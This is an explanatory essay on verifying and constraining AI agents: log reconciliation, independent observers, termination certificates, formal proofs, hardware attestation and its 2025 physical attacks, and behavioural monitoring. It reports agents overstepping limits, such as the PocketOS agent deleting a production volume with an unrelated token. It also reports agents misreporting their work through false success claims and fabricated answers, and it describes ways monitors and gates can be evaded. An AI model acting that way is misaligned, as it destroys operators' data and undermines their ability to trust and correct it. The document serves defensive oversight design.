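Letting the agent only add entries is safer but not enough, because it could add entries for things that never happened. The gate should write each entry itself, from the normalised action it decided on. If the agent's explanation is worth keeping, the gate can store it in a field marked as the agent's statement. The log and its keys should also be on a different machine from the agent, because an agent with administrator rights on a shared machine could read the current key from memory.

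Which outside witness a firm should choose depends on whom it may have to convince. If an engineer denies ordering a deletion, checkpoints held by the firm's security team may be enough, provided she has no access to them. If a customer accuses the firm of a leak, the security team's checkpoints won't persuade the customer, because the firm is a party to the dispute. Cloud providers' logs have the same weakness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail protects its logs with digests but still requires trust in Amazon as the operator, which fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain avoids reliance on a single operator, but each checkpoint then has to wait for the network to confirm it.

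A witness that holds only hashes can confirm that a log of 400 entries with a certain root existed, but it can't restore the entries if the log is lost. The firm therefore needs a second copy of the entries, in storage that neither the agent nor the engineers who run it can delete from. That copy also contains customers' emails, so the firm should encrypt it and keep the key away from the agent.

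## Checking the record against what happened

Suppose the firm's log records that its agent deleted the staging volume, volume 17, at 2:10. Five minutes later, customers start to complain because the production volume, volume 4, is gone. The log entry passes every integrity check, so someone has to compare it with the volumes in the cloud account to find out that it is false.

### Comparing two lists

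Metere turns this comparison into an exact test. It covers a fixed set of things that the agent can change, such as the firm's volumes, files and outgoing mail, and it needs their state before and after a run. The test compares two lists:

- D contains the observed changes between the two states.
- S contains the changes that the log records as approved and successfully executed.

Each item is reduced to an operation and a target, so deleting volume 17 becomes (delete, volume 17). The run passes only if D = S. Both lists are multisets, so the comparison ignores order but counts repeats, and one approved email can't account for two sent emails.

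In the example, the lists are:

S = {(delete, volume 17)}

D = {(delete, volume 4)}

The check fails because the log entry has no matching change and the change has no matching log entry. This suggests that the agent acted on the wrong target.

Now suppose the deletion went correctly and the agent also emailed a customer. The gate approved the text "Service will be back by three", but the customer received "Service will be back by Friday". Both lists contain (send, customer's address), so the check passes. The firm could add a digest of the text to each item, which would reveal any change made after approval. This wouldn't help if the approved text was already wrong, which a gate often can't detect.

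The check also passes if volume 17's label was out of date and the volume still held live data. The log and the cloud account both show that volume 17 is gone, but neither records that the firm still needed it.

The log must be detailed enough for the comparison. Nian and colleagues distinguish covering an action from recording it well enough to reconstruct it. Their example is a log that notes a database call but omits the query. Without the query, nobody can reduce the entry to an operation and a target.

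### What the check catches and misses

Metere lists four failures that the check catches and several that it misses. For the operations agent, they look like this:

| Failure | Example | Only in S | Only in D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate bypass | The agent deletes volume 4 with a stray token | Nothing | Delete volume 4 | Fails |
| Forged record | Someone logs a deletion that never took place | Delete volume 17 | Nothing | Fails |
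| Silent non-execution | The provider reports success but keeps the volume | Delete volume 17 | Nothing | Fails |
| Wrong target | The gate approves volume 17 and the tool deletes volume 4 | Delete volume 17 | Delete volume 4 | Fails |
| Wrong content | An approved email goes out with different text | Nothing | Nothing | Passes |
| Read-only leak | The agent reads a customer record and leaks it through a channel nobody observes | Nothing | Nothing | Passes |
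| Simultaneous change | An attacker edits the configuration file while the agent makes an approved edit | Nothing | Nothing | Passes |

A forged record and an action that silently never ran produce the same mismatch between the record and what happened, so the check can show that something went wrong but not who was at fault.

Metere claims that a run that passes is free of all four failures in the top rows, but a run can also pass when two failures cancel out. If an attacker deletes volume 4 directly and then forges a log entry for an approved deletion of volume 4, both lists contain the same item. The check reads only the entries for executed actions, so it wouldn't detect that no request or approval came first. An engineer could also require a matching request and decision for every execution, but an attacker who can forge the execution entry can probably forge the other two.

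Comparing two snapshots shows only the net change. If the agent makes two approved edits to the configuration file, the log has two entries but the snapshots show one changed file, so an honest run could fail the check. If the agent switches off an alert and later switches it back on, the snapshots show no change. A list of individual events from the provider would avoid both problems.

Other people also use the account, so an engineer who deletes an old volume by hand during the run adds an item to D that has no entry in the agent's log. The firm has to account for everyone's changes to find the ones that the agent made outside the gate. If it counted only changes made with the credential broker's key, it would miss a deletion made with a stray token, like the one at PocketOS.

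In Metere's design, the runtime can repeat the check between rounds, before the task is finished, and end the session if the check fails. Ending the session doesn't restore volume 4, but it might prevent the loss of another volume.

### 27,000 runs and 9,724 payloads

Metere first tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs. Each run had 10 to 200 files, two to eight agents with roles such as "cleaner" and "consolidator", up to 25 rounds, and an approver that accepted every irreversible call. A fifth of the runs were clean. In each of the others, the test program planted one of the four failures halfway through, for example by changing a file without going through the gate. The check passed all 5,400 clean runs and rejected all 21,600 faulty ones.

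This result follows from the definition. A write outside the gate is a change with no log entry, and any program that compares two lists correctly will find it. The experiment therefore shows that the implementation works, but not how often a firm would detect a real bypass. The detection rate depends on whether the bypass appears in D, and in the simulation it always did. Metere is affiliated with Enclawed, LLC, the firm behind the software, so an independent test would be more convincing.

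In the second experiment, ten families of language models wrote 9,724 messages, of which 4,816 were meant to be attacks. A runtime without the protections blocked none of the attacks. The open-source version of Metere's software blocked 76.3% of them and no legitimate messages. The full version, which adds a behaviour monitor, blocked 80.2% of the attacks and 0.6% of the legitimate messages. Metere attributes the misses to models that refused to write an attack or wrote a harmless one, and reports that the software caught every message that really contained a fault.

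These percentages provide very little evidence about reconciliation. A companion paper, *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026), appears to describe the same test setup, in which only forged records go through the comparison of D and S. Pattern filters catch the "gate bypass", "silent failure" and "wrong target" attacks. The "gate bypass" attacks are chat messages that contain typical prompt-injection phrases, the "silent failure" attacks contain secrets such as access keys, and the "wrong target" attacks contain an email address and a phone number.

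The perfect score on real attacks also depends on how Metere identifies them. In the companion paper, a message counts as an attack if it matches a pattern on a second list, which includes all of the gate's own patterns. An attack that matches nothing on that list is left out of the calculation.

Even the forged-record test doesn't use observations of the outside world, because the test program writes both lists itself. For an honest sample it adds an item to both S and D, and for a forgery it adds one only to S.

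### Who reports the changes

Metere describes D as "what the runtime says happened to the world". The main weakness of the check is that the runtime also produces S, so if it records its actions incorrectly, the same error may appear in both lists.

Suppose the gate sends the deletion tool volume number 17, but a bug makes the tool send the provider number 4. The provider deletes volume 4, and the tool's reply repeats the number it received from the gate. The log records the deletion of volume 17. The runtime takes the tool's reply as its evidence of what changed, so D also contains the deletion of volume 17. The check passes, and the wrong-target failure it is supposed to catch becomes a silent failure.

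The firm can avoid this by getting D from a source that the tool can't influence. A small program on another machine could use its own read-only key to get a list of volumes from the provider before and after each run. The tool's bug would then show up as a mismatch. The firm must trust the program, its key and the provider's list to detect wrong deletions, but the program can't delete anything, so it adds little risk.

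*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to engineering software. In one example, an agent has to widen the channels in a battery's cooling plate from 1.5 mm to 1.6 mm. The design program saves the file and reports success, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide. The framework measures the files before and after the change instead of relying on the program's reply. If a required measurement is missing, the result is "unknown", and the work can't continue as if the check had passed.

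This check is stronger than Metere's because it compares the content of the change as well as its target. That is possible because the engineers specified the width in advance. The firm could check a timeout in a configuration file the same way if the ticket stated the correct value, but it could rarely check the text of an email this way.

The planner is a poor choice of observer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which six language models used faulty tools. The agents noticed something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Prompting them to check after each call did not close this gap. They also reported nonexistent problems in 26.8% of the fault-free comparison trials.

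In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently fabricated an answer in 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools. They did so most often when a tool returned only part of the data, and much less often when it rejected the request outright. A monitor that checked the agent's work against the tools' structured outputs reduced fabrication, but it would presumably work less well if those outputs were also wrong.

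### Observers that can't fail together

A second observer is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, study this problem in systems where language models help repair databases and networks. In their design, sensors sign each observation. The signature proves which sensor sent the observation and that nobody altered it, but a misconfigured sensor can put a valid signature on a false reading.

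In the main example, a database has three copies, and the primary copy, which accepts new data, stops answering queries. It may have crashed, in which case the system should promote another copy. But a network fault may have cut the primary off from the observer while it still serves other users. Promoting another copy would then leave two primaries accepting conflicting data. Running ten language models on the failed queries would provide no more evidence than running one, even if all ten diagnosed a crash.

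He and Yu therefore count failure domains, which are groups of sensors that could fail for the same reason. The database example has three: ordinary queries, a management connection that uses a separate network, and a store that records which copy is currently primary. Two arguments for a conclusion count as independent only if they share no observation, sensor or failure domain. Let k be the size of the largest set of arguments for the conclusion in which no two share any of these.

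If the rules of inference are sound and the conclusion is false, each of the k arguments must contain a false observation. The arguments share no domains, so at least k domains must be faulty. The conclusion is therefore true as long as at most k − 1 domains are faulty. Five agents that all rely on one domain give k = 1, while a single agent with evidence from three separate domains can reach k = 3.

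Overlaps between arguments can be hard to see. Suppose observations A, B and C come from different domains, and three arguments depend on A and B, B and C, and A and C respectively. Any two of these arguments share an observation, so k = 1. This value is cautious, because it would take two false observations to spoil all three arguments.

For the firm, the deletion tool's reply and the provider's list of volumes probably belong to one domain, because both come from the provider's interface. A test that loads a customer page from the production database belongs to another. If the list still includes volume 4 but the page won't load, an engineer should find out why before the agent deletes anything else.

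The method depends on a correct map of the domains. If two network connections turn out to share a cable, the guarantee fails, so the map and its author are in the trusted base. Strict evidence requirements can also stop useful work. In an early pilot with 40 incidents, He and Yu's strict verifier blocked every unsafe action, but it also blocked the repair in all 19 incidents where the system should have acted. Their later design sends a read-only probe when the evidence is ambiguous. They wrote the correct answers for their benchmarks themselves and have not tested the design against faults in separate physical machines.

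Full independence is often impossible, and a report should make this clear. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against using the word "verified" by itself. A report should name who or what did the checking, the source of the evidence, how separate the checker was from the agent, any assumptions the two share, and the rule for ending the check. The firm could write that a program with its own key compared the provider's lists from 14:00 and 14:15, and that both lists would be wrong if the provider's interface was faulty.

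### Logs kept by the other side

Many of an agent's actions involve another party that keeps its own records. The mail service, for example, records each email it receives, and the cloud provider records each command. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) shows how the parties to such exchanges can hold each other to account even if they don't trust one another.

In PeerReview, each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. A message goes through these steps:

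1. The sender logs the message and attaches a signed hash of its log up to that entry.
2. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message and sends back a signed hash of its own log.
3. Each side passes the other's signed hash to that computer's witnesses.
4. The witnesses regularly request the log and check that it matches every signed hash they hold.
5. They replay the logged inputs through a reference copy of the software and compare its outputs with the logged outputs.

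Each log entry for a received message needs the sender's signature, so neither side can later deny the exchange or invent a message from the other. If a witness replays a computer's log and gets a different output, it has proof, which anyone can check, that the computer broke the protocol. If a computer doesn't answer, the witnesses mark it only as suspected, because the network may be slow. The computer can clear itself by answering. Every dishonest computer must have at least one honest witness.

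With this kind of exchange, the mail service's signed reply would expose the blind-copy bug if it listed every recipient. If the provider signed a statement that it had deleted volume 4, and the firm logged the deletion as volume 17, the two records would conflict. The mail service and the provider would have to take part, though, and one small customer may not be able to persuade them.

The replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. The gate can meet this condition if the log includes its rules and everything it looked up. A witness could then replay a month of decisions and find any that the rules didn't support. The planner is a language model, which often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer in a replay wouldn't prove that it had malfunctioned.

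PeerReview also can't detect when a computer misreports the world outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station's messages follow the protocol, so detecting the fault requires another station nearby or a satellite image. Similarly, replaying the gate's decisions wouldn't reveal the outdated label on volume 17.

PeerReview also does not detect a fault before it has affected an honest computer. Haeberlen and colleagues write that accountability alone is not enough when a fault can do irrecoverable damage, such as deleting every copy of a file.

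In the strongest form of the protocol, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to a few hundred computers. This wouldn't matter much for the firm, because it deals with only a few counterparties.

### When an agent claims to have finished

Agents often end by claiming that the work is done, and people tend to rely on that claim. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of success. The agents often had the evidence they needed to recognise the failure. In an analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh model that saw only the final images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

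Agents' claims to have finished a task can be much more reliable when the agents must measure the result first. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that produced computer-aided designs in one attempt claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 cases, and 64.1% of those claims were correct. When the agents had to measure the design before making a claim, 96.0% of their claims were correct, but they made claims in about four fifths of the cases.

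Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes, takes the decision to stop away from the agent. Suppose an engineer asks for the total size of all staging volumes. ECT uses three documents:

- The contract specifies the required answer, the volumes and dates it must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. The agent can't edit it.
- The ledger lists the tool calls, with their results, their scope and whether they succeeded.
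- The certificate comes from the agent and contains its answer, the ledger entries that support it and the calculation.

A verifier first checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger. It then checks that no required answer is missing, that each cited call succeeded, and that the results cover the right volumes. Finally, it repeats the calculation. If the agent included a production volume or added the sizes incorrectly, the verifier rejects the claim and gives a reason, and the agent has to continue.

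The first experiment used 36 synthetic tasks, each with eight planted faults, for 288 cases in which the agent should not have stopped. ECT accepted none of them, while the main comparison system accepted 252. A language model that read the complete record accepted only 56, but it also rejected half of the 36 correct answers.

In the second experiment, ECT allowed no unsupported stops in the 66 runs where live agents started from an incomplete state, compared with 40 for a controller without the certificate. Over all 132 runs, including those that started with enough evidence, ECT reached a supported answer in 97 and the other controller in 92. On average, ECT needed about one more agent decision, 2.3 more seconds and a quarter of a cent more per run.

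The faults in the first experiment closely matched the checks ECT performs, so ECT's perfect score has the same limitation as Metere's. The second experiment is more informative because live agents produced the certificates, but it used only one model and 22 main tasks with artificial tools.

ECT also depends on an adapter to write the ledger, and a malicious or faulty adapter can produce a consistent ledger of things that never happened. Liu says that a certificate proves that the recorded trace supports a claim, not that the claim is true. If the agent claims to have deleted volume 17, the tool's reply in the ledger supports the claim, but someone still has to check the provider's list to confirm that the volume is gone.

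### How much auditors find in the record

Reconciliation and ECT require someone to state in advance what should match. For other failures, an auditor has to read the record and judge it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 auditing methods, including simple rules, statistical detectors and language models, on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. It tested some methods before a run, some during it and some afterwards.

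| Stage and question | Material | Simple baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: which permissions are unnecessary? | 1,187 configurations | 0.601 (F1) | 0.695 |
| During: will the run fail? | 376 coding runs | 0.483 (AUC) | 0.818 |
| During: will the run fail? | 660 runs with users and tools | 0.498 (AUC) | 0.645 |
| After: did the run fail? | 376 coding runs | 0.483 (AUC) | 0.850 |
| After: did the run fail? | 660 runs with users and tools | 0.498 (AUC) | 0.665 |
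| After: which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs | 0.119 (correct first choice) | 0.452 |

F1 combines the share of unnecessary permissions that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The rows use different data and measures, so the scores of 0.850 after a run and 0.695 before it don't show that auditing afterwards works better.

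Of the methods used before a run, a language model did best, but it was only slightly better than flagging every permission as unnecessary. Some of the data were also too easy. In one of the six sources, the necessary permission always came first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item got a perfect score.

The scores during a run are averages over the first quarter, half, three quarters and all of it. On the coding runs, one method based on how steps depended on each other scored 0.742 after the first quarter and 0.804 with the complete run. But a method that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 after the first quarter. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and the size of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run. A live monitor couldn't use this clue, because there is no way to tell when a quarter of the run is over while it is still going.

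On the runs with users and tools, no method scored as high as 0.70 at any point, even with the complete record. More evidence from the same kind of trace barely helped. The trace may have lacked the necessary facts, or the methods may have been unable to use them. Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The last row is probably the most relevant to an incident investigation. People had already identified the decisive mistake in each run. The auditors were told that the run had failed and had to find that mistake. GPT-5.5 chose the right step in 45.2% of the runs. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The eleven models in the main comparison received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so missing text may have caused some of their errors.

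An investigator at the firm would therefore be unwise to give a log to a language model and accept the first step it names. She could use its answer as a place to start reading, and use the provider's list of volumes to establish what the agent actually deleted.

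## Checking the trusted components themselves

The firm's gate can break all four of its promises, so the firm needs reason to believe the gate works before it handles a real deletion. Engineers can prove facts about the gate's code, have hardware report which code a machine loaded, or watch what the software does while it runs. Each method still requires the firm to trust something else.

### Proving a small kernel correct

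Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely. One of the best examples today is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. A kernel keeps programs out of each other's memory, so if the firm ran its planner and gate as separate programs on seL4, a hijacked planner couldn't alter the gate's memory.

The seL4 project has proved three kinds of statement, with software checking every step:

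- Functional correctness: the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes and does nothing else.
- Binary correctness: the machine code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- Security: a kernel that follows the specification stops a program from changing another program's data, interfering with its resources or learning its secrets without permission.

Not every version of the kernel has all three proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists what has to be true for them to apply:

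- The hand-written assembly code is correct. On ARM processors, this is about 340 lines.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches properly.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory. Network cards commonly write to memory this way, so someone has to verify their drivers too.
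- For confidentiality, secrets can leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

The argument is weaker for the kernel's own use of virtual memory than for the rest. The developers worked out which conditions make this use safe, but they admit that the machine-checked proof doesn't guarantee that their list is complete.

According to the project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the developers finished that proof in 2009, but in that time people have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code. This is the pattern one would expect, although the project did the counting itself.

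The gate would still be an ordinary program running on this kernel, and isolation would not prevent errors in its own logic, such as reading an empty region field as "all regions". The isolation also depends on how the firm sets up the system, because the integrity theorem requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other. If an engineer gives the planner write access to the gate's memory for debugging, that requirement is no longer met and the theorem does not guarantee the gate's integrity.

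### Proving the rules engine

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effort for the part of a gate that applies the rules. Cedar is an open-source language, developed largely at Amazon Web Services, for writing rules that permit or forbid actions. Its engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

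The proofs cover a model of Cedar, not the code that runs in production. The developers wrote the model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that it has seven properties. For example, a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, the order of the rules never changes the answer, and every function finishes. They then wrote the production code in Rust and compared it with the model on millions of random inputs.

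The Lean model has 1,673 lines and the production Rust code has 15,693, so the proofs cover a much simpler program than the one customers use. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly, but the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. They could have deployed code generated from the Lean model instead, but few developers know Lean, and a bug in Lean's compiler could have created security holes.

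Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Random testing exposed 21 more bugs in various components. Six of these were found by comparing the production engine with its model, which is a good reason not to rely on the proofs alone. The parser, which reads the written rules, has no model, and if it misreads a rule, the engine can apply the wrong rule even when the engine itself works correctly. Tests that printed a rule and read it back found another six of the 21 bugs.

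Even a flawless engine can't make a bad rule safe. Suppose an engineer at the firm misspells "label" in a Cedar rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteVolume", resource)
when { resource.lable == "production" };
```

Another rule permits the agent to delete any volume at an engineer's request. The forbid rule refers to a field called "lable", which the inventory doesn't have, so evaluating the rule causes an error. Cedar ignores rules that cause errors, which leaves only the permit rule, so the agent can delete a production volume. All seven proven properties still hold, because the forbid rule never applied.

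Cedar's validator would catch this mistake if the firm ran it, because it checks each rule against a description of the valid fields. It wouldn't catch a rule that compares the label with "prod" when the inventory uses "production", because both values are ordinary text. It also couldn't detect that volume 17's label was out of date.

Proof can help check changes to the rules. *Cedar* (2024) describes a verified compiler that turns rules into logical formulas. A solver can then search for a request that the old rules refuse and the new ones allow, or show that none exists. An engineer still has to decide whether the old rules were what the firm wanted.

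### Attestation, step by step

A proof applies to one version of the code. The firm also needs to know that the machine it gives its cloud key to is running that version, not an older gate or one with the checks removed.

Attestation is one way to check a trusted component. It usually relies on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a computer that the hardware protects from the rest of the machine. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can hide a computation from the cloud provider and produce a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. A confidential virtual machine applies this protection to a whole virtual computer.

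Suppose the firm rents a server for its gate and wants to release the cloud key only if the approved gate is running there:

1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of protected software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the gate. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The firm sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
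3. The protected software creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that covers the measurements, the random number and the new public key, using a signing key that ordinary software can't read.
4. The firm checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The firm compares the measurements with the values it expects.
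6. If they match, the firm encrypts the cloud key so that only the holder of the new private key can read it, and sends it to the server.

A matching report identifies the code the machine loaded. If the approved gate contains the blind-copy bug, it still has the expected measurement and receives the cloud key. If an attacker later exploits another bug to change the gate's memory, the start-up measurement stays the same. The measurement also doesn't cover a rules file that the gate reads after start-up, unless the software measures that file too.

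The firm no longer has to take the cloud provider's word for which gate is running, but it now has to trust the chip maker's design and certificates, the secrecy of the signing key, and whoever sets the expected values. An error in those values can cause a genuine component to fail attestation or a malicious one to pass. NVIDIA reported that some of its genuine graphics processors (GPUs) could fail because it had permanently switched off faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the change. Such false alarms are inconvenient, but passing a malicious component is dangerous. If an engineer approves the hash of a gate that contains a malicious library, that gate will pass every check.

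### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to a whole agent platform called Omega. It assumes an attacker who controls the cloud provider's software, including the host operating system, the network and the storage.

Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and divides it into three privilege levels. A small monitor has the most privilege. The platform and an orchestrator, which contains the gate, come next. The agents and the language model have the least. An agent can't reach the network directly, so every tool call and every message to another agent goes through the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy. The model runs on a GPU with its own memory protection and attestation.

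Attesting everything for each task would be slow, so Omega attests the platform once and stores the measurements of the agent's code and the model. For each task, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with the stored ones. The user receives a report that connects the result to the software that produced it.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
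| Attesting the platform | 8.3 s |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 s |
| Attesting the agent | 1.6 s |
| Attesting one task's input and output | About 0.2 s |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | 39.8 ms |
| Time per agent turn, compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent | 5% to 20% lower |
| Compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% higher |
| Compared with containers, a lighter form of isolation | 36% higher |

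The last three rows exclude attestation time and come from a prototype without the hardware privilege levels or the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate test that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time. This seems plausible because agents make few calls and each switch takes about a hundredth of a millisecond. But the tests don't show that the levels would keep a hostile agent away from the gate.

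In each of five scenarios, the policy check reduced the success rate of scripted attacks from between 90% and 100% to zero. However, Bodea and colleagues wrote each scenario's policy with the attack in mind, and in one scenario the result depends on the user refusing a suspicious request. The policies didn't fully restore the agents' usefulness. With the strongest model, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions, 71.2% when the attacker's text was present, and 81% when the policy was also active.

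Omega's trusted base consists of the protected hardware and the runtime system. The prototype's platform uses Linux and a Python orchestrator, so it is much larger than seL4, and nobody has proved it correct. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once Omega has validated it, and they don't defend against a later compromise. They also list attestation as the defence against a backdoored model. Attestation can catch a model swapped after the provider registers it, but a model that already had the backdoor at registration would match its hash.

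A formal proof of Omega's attestation protocol shows that a user who accepts the final report has a result from a genuine Omega instance, assuming the hardware's own reports are sound. The proof uses Tamarin, a tool that analyses protocols against an attacker who can read and change any network message.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, undermine this assumption when an attacker has physical access to the server. All three target the connection between the processor and its memory.

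The most recent of these attacks, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had fully trusted status. The researchers could then sign valid reports for software running without any protection, and a customer checking the signature would have found nothing wrong. The attack showed that a valid signature does not prove that the reported code is running inside protected hardware. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

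Researchers extracted a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. If the firm ran its gate in such a machine, an attacker could steal the key that signs approvals.

Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 building equipment to attack these systems physically. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and defenders of these systems had often argued that physical attacks need expensive laboratory equipment.

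The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and pointed to a 2021 publication that had already stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Despite this position, AMD released firmware updates in December 2025 for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

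The makers stated these limits in advance, but Chuang and colleagues found many services that use the hardware specifically so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Omega's threat model has a similar tension. It assumes that the attacker controls the cloud infrastructure but excludes physical attacks, so Omega protects against the operator's software but not against an employee with physical access to the servers.

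Intel advises customers to find out how their machines are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors from a list. These checks help, but they put the data centre's operator back in the trusted base. Trusting the operator is probably acceptable for a firm renting from a large cloud provider, because attestation would still protect it from a hacked administrator account, but it would be a poor choice if the machine belonged to a stranger.

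Attackers don't always need physical access either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack that let attackers forge attestation reports by using start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model already treats as untrusted. The firm therefore has to trust the chip maker's implementation as well as its design.

### Watching the agent instead of identifying the code

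Attestation of the loaded code can't show that an agent has started following instructions hidden in a file, because the code hasn't changed. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) address this with AEGIS, a system for shared research computers (not the Aegis gate that signs its log entries). They call their method behavioural attestation, although it is closer to monitoring.

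AEGIS starts with a profile of what the agent's task requires, such as the folders it may read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. A probe in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, connections and program launches. Every second, the probe sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared storage, or suspend or end its job.

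Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on a single machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all 12 attempts, with a median delay of about 500 ms. The delay mostly reflects the test's design, because each attack began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. An attack that began just after a report would presumably take nearly a second to detect. With a report every 10 seconds, the median delay rose to 5 seconds.

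The agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them, depending on the attack. The amounts were almost the same in a separate simulation where all four attacks succeeded in sending out their data, so the real attacks had probably finished too. A password fits into 50 bytes. At PocketOS, a system like this might have flagged the agent's direct connection to the hosting company, but one call was enough to delete the database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't prevent the first step of an attack.

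Li and colleagues also ran the simulation with individual checks turned off. Without the search for known attack phrases, AEGIS detected three of the four attacks. That search is off by default, so 75% is the fairer figure for a standard installation in the simulation. AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions in six workflows, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each action independently had a 7% chance of causing a false alarm, there would still be no false alarms in 42 actions about 5% of the time.

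The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time with reports every second. The probe had a higher overhead and slowed file reads by 28% in a stress test that only read files.

None of this shows that any code is correct. A gate that approves the wrong deletion could stay within its usual files and addresses, and AEGIS would find no violation. An overly broad profile, like an overly broad rule in the gate, permits actions it should forbid. AEGIS can use a language model to write the profile from a task description, so a person should review the result.

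AEGIS relies on the kernel, the job scheduler, and the program that collects the probe's data. An attacker with full control of the machine could feed the verifier false summaries. The firm could use hardware attestation to check that the machine started with the approved kernel and probe, but it would still depend on that kernel having no flaw that lets the agent take control later.

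## Choosing between prevention, reversal and detection

AEGIS detected every attack in its tests after about half a second, but by then the data was probably gone. That would have been fast enough if the agent had only changed a setting that an engineer could change back. A firm needs to know how long each effect stays reversible before it decides which actions to prevent and which it can rely on reversing.

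### The recovery window

Detection can stand in for prevention only if someone finds the failure and undoes it while undoing is still possible:

detection time + response time < recovery window

Detection time runs from when the action takes effect until a person or a program recognises the failure. Response time runs from then until the undo is complete, so it includes waking an engineer and waiting for a supplier to answer.

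Suppose the firm's provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the agent deletes the wrong volume at 17:00 on a Friday. If customers complain within minutes, an engineer can restore the volume the same evening. If it holds billing data that nobody opens until 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the data is gone. The average delay in responding is therefore a poor guide to whether a deletion can be reversed. Because agents also run on weekends, a team that handles most alerts within an hour can still miss the window.

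Some effects, such as disclosing a customer's data to an outsider, have no recovery window, because the firm can't make the outsider forget the data. A mail service that holds each message for 30 seconds creates a short window, which a program could use but a person probably couldn't. If a password leaks, the firm has to replace it before a thief first uses it, and the firm doesn't know when that will be.

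| Action by the operations agent | Recovery window | What the firm can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the configuration file | As long as the old version exists | Checks afterwards, if a bad setting does little harm at first |
| Delete a volume that the provider keeps for 48 hours | 48 hours | A gate for production, and alerts that someone reads on weekends |
| Delete a volume with no undo | None | A gate and a second engineer |
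| Email customer data to an outsider | None after delivery | A gate, or a hold before sending |

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 took nine seconds. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and deleted a volume to fix it. The agent used a token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

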